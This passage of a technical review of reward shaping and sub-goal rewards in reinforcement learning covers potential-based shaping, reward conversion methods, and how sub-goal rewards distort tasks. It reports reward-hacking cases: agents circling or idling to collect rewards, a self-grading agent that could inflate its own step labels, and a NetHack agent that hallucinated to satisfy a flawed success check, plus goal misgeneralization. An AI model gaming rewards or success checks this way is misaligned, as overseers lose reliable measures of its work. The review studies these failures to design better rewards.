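| Robot arm: final success rate | 63% | 73% | 53% | 51% |

The simpler potential did worst in two of the three tasks, although the theorem guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that reaches a sub-goal earns a small reward and loses it on the next step, so moving on looks like a mistake until the agent has learned the value of the states beyond it. After 1,000 episodes in the four-rooms task, agents with this potential took 552 steps on average, compared with 25 for agents without shaping, though individual runs varied widely.

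Random sub-goals did nearly as well as the ones people chose in the four-rooms task, where about 65% of the random states were on an optimal route. None of the random states for the robot arm were on an optimal route. The arm's final success rates come from only ten training runs per method, and the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. The best value of η was a hundredth of the goal's reward in both navigation tasks, and a much larger value could slow learning.

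Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain these results. Many algorithms learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return after taking that action. Wiewiora proved that potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as starting the Q-values at Φ and using the ordinary reward. The potential is therefore a first guess at the Q-values, which saves time if it is good but which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad.

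The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy, which nobody knows before training. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid where an agent collects four flags in order and then goes to the goal, losing 1 point per step. With n flags collected and an estimated t steps for the task, their potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

There are five stages, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8, the estimated number of steps per stage, with each flag.

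Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, calculate the guess automatically. Their agent learns how to travel between nearby sub-goals, uses this to work out each sub-goal's value, and sets the potential of other states from the sub-goals near them. In a grid of four rooms, with doorways as sub-goals and travel models learned in advance, the agent found the best policy much faster than the same algorithm without sub-goals. But very poorly chosen sub-goals could harm performance.

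The benefit can be smaller for algorithms that use advantages. Potential-based rewards lower an action's expected return and the average return for its state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change. PPO can still benefit while its critic is inaccurate, because the critic receives informative rewards earlier, but the extra rewards would make no difference with a perfect critic.

GRPO cancels potential-based rewards without a critic. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so these rewards change every return by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes the change. For example, if the DoorKey potentials are 1/3 for holding the key and 2/3 for having opened the door, with no discounting, failed rollout B earns 1/3 twice and loses 2/3 when time runs out. Its added rewards total 0, the same as those of failed rollout C. If B kept its 2/3, GRPO could learn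 from the difference, but the theorem would no longer apply. A designer who gives GRPO one total per rollout has to choose between useful partial credit and the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

### Converting other rewards

Deciding which actions deserve a bonus is often easier than writing a potential function. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from arbitrary bonuses during training. Their potential depended on the action as well as the state, and they believed that starting it at zero would preserve the best policy.

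Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the proof. The shaping lowers an action's expected return by its current potential, not by its initial one. Once the potentials of different actions differ, the ranking of the actions can change. The original experiments used only good advice, so they didn't reveal the problem. Adding the current potential back when choosing an action fixes the ranking, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning.

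Their alternative to using a potential, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), pushes the policy towards the advice at first and gradually reduces this influence to zero, so the agent finishes training on the original reward alone. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning with good advice and still reached the best policy with bad advice.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other conversions on Montezuma's Revenge. The extra reward was for reaching unfamiliar screens, not sub-goals. One method, PBIM, gives this reward during the episode and cancels it with a single deduction at the end. Because the deduction is discounted, it must be much larger than the early rewards it cancels. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling rewards worth 1 at the start takes a deduction of about 23,000. Agents trained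 with PBIM never scored a point. Deducting each reward one step after it was given worked better, but not as well as leaving the exploration reward unchanged. PIES did well at first, then got worse as its extra reward approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, adjusts the extra reward only when it would change which actions look worthwhile. It uses separate critics for the game's reward and the extra reward. Suppose the current policy's expected return from the game is 0.66 in some state, and one action would lead to only 0.43 but earn an extra reward of 0.3. If no other extra rewards are involved, the action's total of 0.73 makes it look better than the current policy, so ADOPS cuts the extra reward to just under 0.23, which brings the total just below 0.66. ADOPS would not change an extra reward of 0.2, because the total would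 be only 0.63. It raises the extra reward when that reward would make a good action look bad.

This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because their result is about rewards that preserve the best policies in every environment, while ADOPS uses estimates of what actions are worth in the environment at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. This set is broader than potential-based shaping.

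The ADOPS guarantee depends on accurate critics, and on training not settling on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. Critics are inaccurate early in training, so a second version, ADOPES, phases in the adjustments gradually. In tests on only one game, with 20 runs each, both versions scored significantly higher than PIES, and ADOPES also beat the unadjusted exploration reward. ADOPS accepts any extra reward, so it could in principle adjust sub-goal bonuses too, but Forbes and colleagues didn't try this.

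### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the theorem to protect an agent from a model's mistakes. Their method, VLM-PBRS, shows a small vision-language model pairs of images from the agent's attempts and asks which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score r for each image, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

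e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

The method maps each score to a value between 0 and 0.9 and uses that value as the potential, except in terminal states, where the potential is zero. The goal's reward is 1, so the agent still receives a positive reward for reaching the goal even though the potential drops to zero.

They compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, which learns scores in a similar way but pays them directly as rewards. Both also received the outcome reward. The tasks involved a simulated robot arm, with five training runs per method, and guessing would give about 49.5% correct comparisons:

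| Task | Correct comparisons | Scores as a potential | Scores as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | faster learning | similar gain |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | faster learning | worse policies |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | faster learning | worse policies |
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster learning | worse policies |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster learning | similar gain |
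| Open a door | 48.5% | slight gain | worse than outcome reward alone |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slight gain | worse than outcome reward alone |

The direct reward interfered with learning on the burner task even though 70% of the comparisons were correct. Agents never did worse with the potential than with the outcome reward alone, although learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen tasks (the first three rows) than in the other tasks.

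Müller and Kudenko separated the effect of accuracy from that of the task by replacing the model on the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, agents did worse than usual early on, but still learned to open the door and eventually overtook agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards may have made the agents explore more.

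They argue that a bad potential slows learning without risking a worse final policy. That is true if training lasts long enough, and it held in these tasks. But the agents in Okudo and Yamada's four rooms also used a potential covered by the theorem, and many still couldn't find their way after 1,000 episodes.

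## How sub-goal rewards distort the intended task

Few of the sub-goal rewards that researchers use are potential-based, so there is usually no guarantee that the best way to earn them is also the best way to do the task. Agents sometimes collect reward in ways that don't serve the task at all, which researchers call reward hacking. Even without hacking, a badly designed sub-goal reward can slow down training or teach the agent to pursue a step that the task no longer needs. These problems have different causes, and fixing one may not fix another.

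### Collecting the same reward again

In an early example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Suppose the bicycle earns a reward of 0.01 for every metre it gets closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle 40 metres across, it gets about 40 metres closer during half of each lap and moves back during the other half. Each lap earns about 0.4, so 25 laps earn about as much as riding a kilometre straight to the goal.

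Subtracting 0.01 for every metre moved in the wrong direction would make the total reward for each lap zero. St-Arnaud and colleagues' dense version of DoorKey applies the same kind of penalty per tile, and potential-based rewards extend the idea to any score. Another option is to reward the agent only when it gets closer than it has previously been in that attempt, as VLLR does with its progress estimates.

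### Stopping before the end

Rewarding each sub-goal only once prevents this looping, but the agent may still stop partway. Yin and colleagues used this rule in their StructRL system and found that in some rollouts the robot collected its sub-goal rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

Finishing a task earns 2, about three times as much as all the sub-goals in an average task combined, so idling wasn't the best behaviour available. But if the robot rarely manages the last part of a task, trying usually earns it no more than idling, so training does little to favour one over the other.

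StructRL's pacing rule discourages waiting while sub-goals remain, but does nothing once the robot has collected them all. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule didn't eliminate idling, but they don't say how often it happened.

A more direct remedy is to charge for time. Yin and colleagues did this in the reward they built from Robometer, the model that estimates progress from camera images, for their comparison with StructRL. Until the task succeeds, the robot receives this reward after each chunk of actions:

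reward = 0.07 × (p − 1)

Here p is the estimated progress, from 0 to 1, and 0.07 is the rounded value for GR00T-N1.5. A robot that idles at p = 0.8 loses 0.014 per chunk. If the reward were 0.07 × p instead, it would gain 0.056 per chunk, and about 36 chunks of idling would earn as much as finishing the task.

Penalizing an agent for each time step can backfire if a failure ends the attempt. In a game where the agent can fall into a hole, for example, falling in early would bring a smaller total penalty than searching for the goal and running out of time.

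### Too many sub-goals

Splitting a task into more sub-goals makes rewards more frequent, but this helps only up to a point. Yin and colleagues had a language model break the 16 RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks into finer and finer steps, and trained GR00T-N1.5 separately at each level of detail. The examples in the table come from a task that involves putting chicken and a vegetable in a bowl and putting the bowl in the fridge. The last column shows the reward for completing the sub-goals in an average task at the demonstrators' pace, which can be compared with the reward of 2 for finishing the task.

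| Sub-goals per task (average) | Example of what earns a reward | Success rate | Total for sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the finished task | 40.2% | 0 |
| 1 | chicken in the bowl | 45.9% | 0.3 |
| 2.4 | also vegetable in the bowl, bowl in the fridge | 49.1% | 0.7 |
| 5 | also grasping each object | 50.4% | 1.5 |
| 10 | also approaching and lifting each object | 46.6% | 3.0 |
| 14 | also closing the gripper, holding food above the bowl | 44.1% | 4.2 |
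| 29 | five or six checks for each grasp or placement | 43.6% | 8.7 |
| 52 | ten or eleven checks for each grasp or placement | 37.6% | 15.6 |

The robot did worse with 52 sub-goals than with none, except on the longest tasks. On the shortest tasks, success fell from 60.3% with only the outcome reward to 54.0% with 52 sub-goals. On medium-length tasks, it fell from 52.3% to 45.0%. On the longest tasks, it rose slightly, from 25.1% to 26.9%. An outcome reward gives the least guidance on long tasks, so even poor sub-goals may help there.

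Adding sub-goals places more of the rewards in the middle of a movement, before the robot has achieved anything, and increases the total reward available for sub-goals. Yin and colleagues tested these two changes separately.

To test timing, they kept the lists with five sub-goals per task but moved 78 of the 80 checks to an earlier point in the same movement. The average shift was 3.1 chunks, or about 50 simulator steps. In one task, the robot earned the reward for grasping a straw before it had finished grasping it. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

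This result also matters for methods that find boundaries automatically, because it shows that rewarding a robot too early can do harm. However, the shift was much larger than typical boundary errors. For example, CycleVLA's boundaries were off by 5.7 steps on average.

To test the effect of the total sub-goal reward, they kept the lists with 14 sub-goals per task but capped the combined sub-goal reward in each rollout. The success rate rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, closing more than half of the gap to the best setting.

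Both effects are larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, but those evaluations don't measure how much the results would vary if Yin and colleagues retrained the robot. They also didn't run either test with 52 sub-goals, where performance was worst. The quality of the sub-goals changed along with their number, because the experiment dropped StructRL's usual requirement that each one represent real progress. With that requirement, StructRL uses 2.4 sub-goals per task and comes within 1.3 points of the best result, so filtering out weak sub-goals may matter more than finding the ideal number.

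### Too much weight

A short list of sub-goals can also dominate training if each one earns too much. Yin and colleagues varied the size of StructRL's sub-goal rewards while keeping the reward for finishing at 2:

| Reward per sub-goal at the demonstrators' pace | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 49.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.0% |
| 1.0 | 46.5% |

The smallest sub-goal reward worked no better than none, and the largest was somewhat too big. Between those two, the size made little difference.

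MiRA was more sensitive to the weight on its progress rewards. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a weight of 0.3 raised the success rate, but weights of 0.5 or more led to lower success rates than no progress rewards. The success rates at weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 match 51, 60 and 42 successes out of 165 tasks, the size of WebArena-Lite. If the test used 165 tasks, the drop from 60 to 42 is fairly convincing, but chance could explain much of the difference between 51 and 42.

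Comparing the total reward for sub-goals with the reward for finishing the task is not enough to predict whether a sub-goal weight is safe. In MiRA, the sub-goal rewards were never worth more than the task itself. With a weight of 0.8, going from no progress to full progress earns 0.8, while success earns 1. In StructRL's most extreme setting, the robot earns 2.4 from the sub-goals in an average task and 2 for finishing, but it still did better than with the outcome reward alone.

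One possible reason is that the checks differ in accuracy. StructRL reads object positions from the simulator, while MiRA relies on a network's estimate of progress. A larger weight also magnifies that network's mistakes. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. In practice, designers have to try several weights and compare success rates.

### False completions

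A mistake in a completion check becomes more serious when an agent trains on it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour triggers the mistake. This effect is hard to measure. An agent can actually complete every milestone and then give a wrong answer, so the runs in which MiRA's agent completed all four milestones and still failed aren't evidence that it exploited the checker. A drop in the checker's accuracy during training would be better evidence, but Wang and colleagues don't report how that accuracy changed.

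The risk is especially clear when an agent grades its own steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Self-Guide. Before each action, a language model writes a short assessment of how the attempt is going and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. During training, these labels can give rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1 respectively, in addition to a reward of 1 for completing the task.

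At full weight, an agent could exploit this by labelling every step positive. It would earn 5 for failing an ALFWorld task after the full 50 steps, but only 2 for completing one in 10. Training adjusts the labels as well as the actions, so it could teach the agent to do this.

On WebShop, rewarding the labels from the start of training lowered the agent's success rate to 39.7%, from 49.2% when it wrote the same kind of assessments but earned nothing for them. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's poor judgement early in training. Inflated labels could have the same effect, and we can't tell from the success rates alone which explanation is right.

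Training the 1.7B model to imitate a 32B model's assessments of recorded attempts didn't solve the problem. Using the learned assessments as a reward made further training unstable. The proposed explanation is that the agent's behaviour had moved away from the recordings. Using the assessments only as advice didn't bring lasting gains either, so the reward wasn't the only difficulty.

*Motif* (2023), an earlier system, provides a clearer example of an agent exploiting a completion check, although the check was for the whole task. It trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. A language model compared pairs of game messages, and a second network learned from these comparisons to score each message. The agent received the scores as an extra reward. Messages about exploration, such as the one shown when a door opens, scored well.

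In one task, the agent also earned 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, it succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to:

- survive, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold;
- kill the mold and eat it, which causes hallucinations;
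- stay near another monster without attacking, until the monster appeared to be the Oracle.

The test for success checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it counted the hallucination.

The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can lead to bad behaviour together even though each leads to good behaviour alone. The evidence that each leads to good behaviour alone is incomplete. Agents with only *Motif*'s reward did play sensibly, but agents with only the Oracle reward never became good enough to show how they would behave. A simpler explanation is that the success test already had a flaw, and the agent learned from the extra reward the survival skills it needed to exploit that flaw.

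This kind of exploit is hard to predict from the reward. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. *Motif* still performed well on a version of the task that didn't count success during hallucinations, but its success rate was lower.

It is hard to know how common such exploits are. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, including the hallucinating agent, because researchers often share these stories informally and don't document them. The collection gives examples of what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

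One possible remedy is to keep updating the checker as the agent's behaviour changes. *Motif* learned its reward from a fixed set of recordings before training the agent. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward and the agent together, using a language model's judgements of messages the agent has just seen. This system matched *Motif* on several NetHack tasks.

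The system was designed to avoid the need for recordings, not to prevent exploitation, and two features would limit its use against exploitation. The language model is much slower than the game, so in the paper's setup it judges at most about 0.04% of the agent's observations. It also judges only the text of a message, so judging the same text again won't help if the message is misleading.

### Valuing the step for itself

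An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step even when it no longer helps. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a maze with keys and chests, where the agent needed one key to open each chest. The agent earned a reward for every chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys, so this experiment did not use a sub-goal reward.

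During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key leads to a reward, so collecting all the keys is a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless, but the agent routinely collected all ten before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its rewards.

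Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when those substitutes are easier to learn or give more frequent feedback. Sub-goals often have both properties, so rewarding them directly might strengthen the effect, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

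*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to compare the true goal of collecting chests with a substitute that also rewards keys. With three keys and ten chests, the two goals favour similar behaviour, although the substitute encourages the agent to collect keys somewhat too early. With ten keys and three chests, the substitute encourages long detours for surplus keys that delay collecting the chests. A designer who tested a key reward only in mazes with few keys could easily miss this problem. The comparison concerns what each goal rewards, so it doesn't show how an agent trained with a key reward would behave.

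Neither potential-based rewards nor removing the sub-goal rewards late in training can fully solve this problem. Langosco and colleagues' agent received only the outcome reward throughout training and still learned to collect useless keys.

More varied training environments are a better option. In a second experiment, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this. An agent that had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety. It still relied on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around that corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large. The equivalent for a sub-goal would be to include some tasks where the step is unnecessary,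 such as a DoorKey level with the door already open.

### Could step-level rewards reduce hacking?

One can also argue that step-level rewards make reward hacking less likely. An outcome reward doesn't depend on how the agent achieved the result, so the agent can earn it through any loophole in the final test. Checking intermediate steps should leave less room for shortcuts.

*Motif* provides some support for this. Agents that received only NetHack's own reward rushed into the dungeon before they were strong enough to survive there. Agents that received only the language model's reward lived longer, fought more monsters and were less likely to kill their pets. They even earned a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. The language model's preferences seem to reflect aspects of good play that the score didn't measure. But the same kind of reward also helped an agent find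 the hallucination trick.

In a coding experiment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared a reward for passing all of a program's tests with partial credit for each test passed. The amount of reward hacking was about the same in the end. Partial credit still depends only on the finished program, however, so the result is weak evidence about rewards for the steps that lead to it.

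The argument is also weaker when sub-goal rewards are added to the outcome reward, because an agent that finds a loophole still receives the full outcome reward. The sub-goals would be a stronger safeguard if the agent had to complete them for its success to count. In the Oracle task, for example, success could count only after the agent reaches the sixth level.

But a strict requirement would also reject legitimate successes that take a different route. Requiring all four of MiRA's milestones, for example, would have denied the reward to 40% of its agent's successes. Requirements therefore make more sense for steps that every solution needs, such as opening the only door.

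### Comparing the remedies

A cap on the total sub-goal reward is simple and still gives partial credit to failed attempts. In StructRL, it recovered some of the performance lost to an overlong list of sub-goals. Applying the cap by scaling down every reward keeps some guidance throughout the task, while giving full rewards until the total reaches the cap leaves the final steps with no guidance. A cap doesn't correct rewards that come too early or go to the wrong behaviour.

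A fixed total, as in RLDS, is stricter, but it gives up the partial credit that makes sub-goals useful when successes are rare.

Another approach is to change the weight during training. Self-Guide has a trust schedule, which gives the agent's self-assessments no weight until training step 40. The weight then rises to full by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls to zero by step 80. The remaining 20 steps use only the outcome reward. For the 1.7B model on WebShop, the results were:

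| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no assessments | 32.0% |
| Assessments rewarded from the start | 39.7% |
| Assessments written but not rewarded | 49.2% |
| Trust schedule without the final fade | 53.2% |
| Full trust schedule | 56.3% |

Delaying the reward for the assessments clearly mattered, and starting it at step 15 or 25 also gave worse results than starting at step 40. The final fade added only about three points. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came simply from writing the assessments. Rewarding them on schedule added 0.8 to 8.5 points across three models and three benchmarks.

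When to start using the reward depends on where it comes from. Self-Guide introduces it later because it comes from the agent's own judgments, which are poor at first. VLLR uses its progress estimates only at the beginning, when the agent needs the most help, because a separate model can already provide them.

Fading out the sub-goal reward means the agent finishes its training on the intended task. Wang and colleagues suggest trying this with MiRA's milestones. But it can fail, as PIES did on Montezuma's Revenge. Fading probably works best if the agent can already succeed often enough to learn from the outcome reward alone.

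Designers should record task success separately from the total reward, whichever remedy they choose. If sub-goal completions keep rising while success stays flat, the agent may be idling, exploiting the checker or stuck on the last step. The total reward would rise in all three cases, so a designer who tracked only that would miss the problem.

Keeping success and progress separate can also help within the training algorithm. MiRA has one network that predicts success and another that estimates progress. When Wang and colleagues trained the first network to predict progress rewards as well, it became worse at distinguishing successes from failures (its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.70), and the agent's success rate fell from 36.4% to 32.8%.

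A separate record of success can mislead if the test for success is flawed. In the Oracle task, the agent's recorded success rate was about 30%, which looked like a breakthrough. The researchers discovered the hallucinations only when they examined how the agent played.
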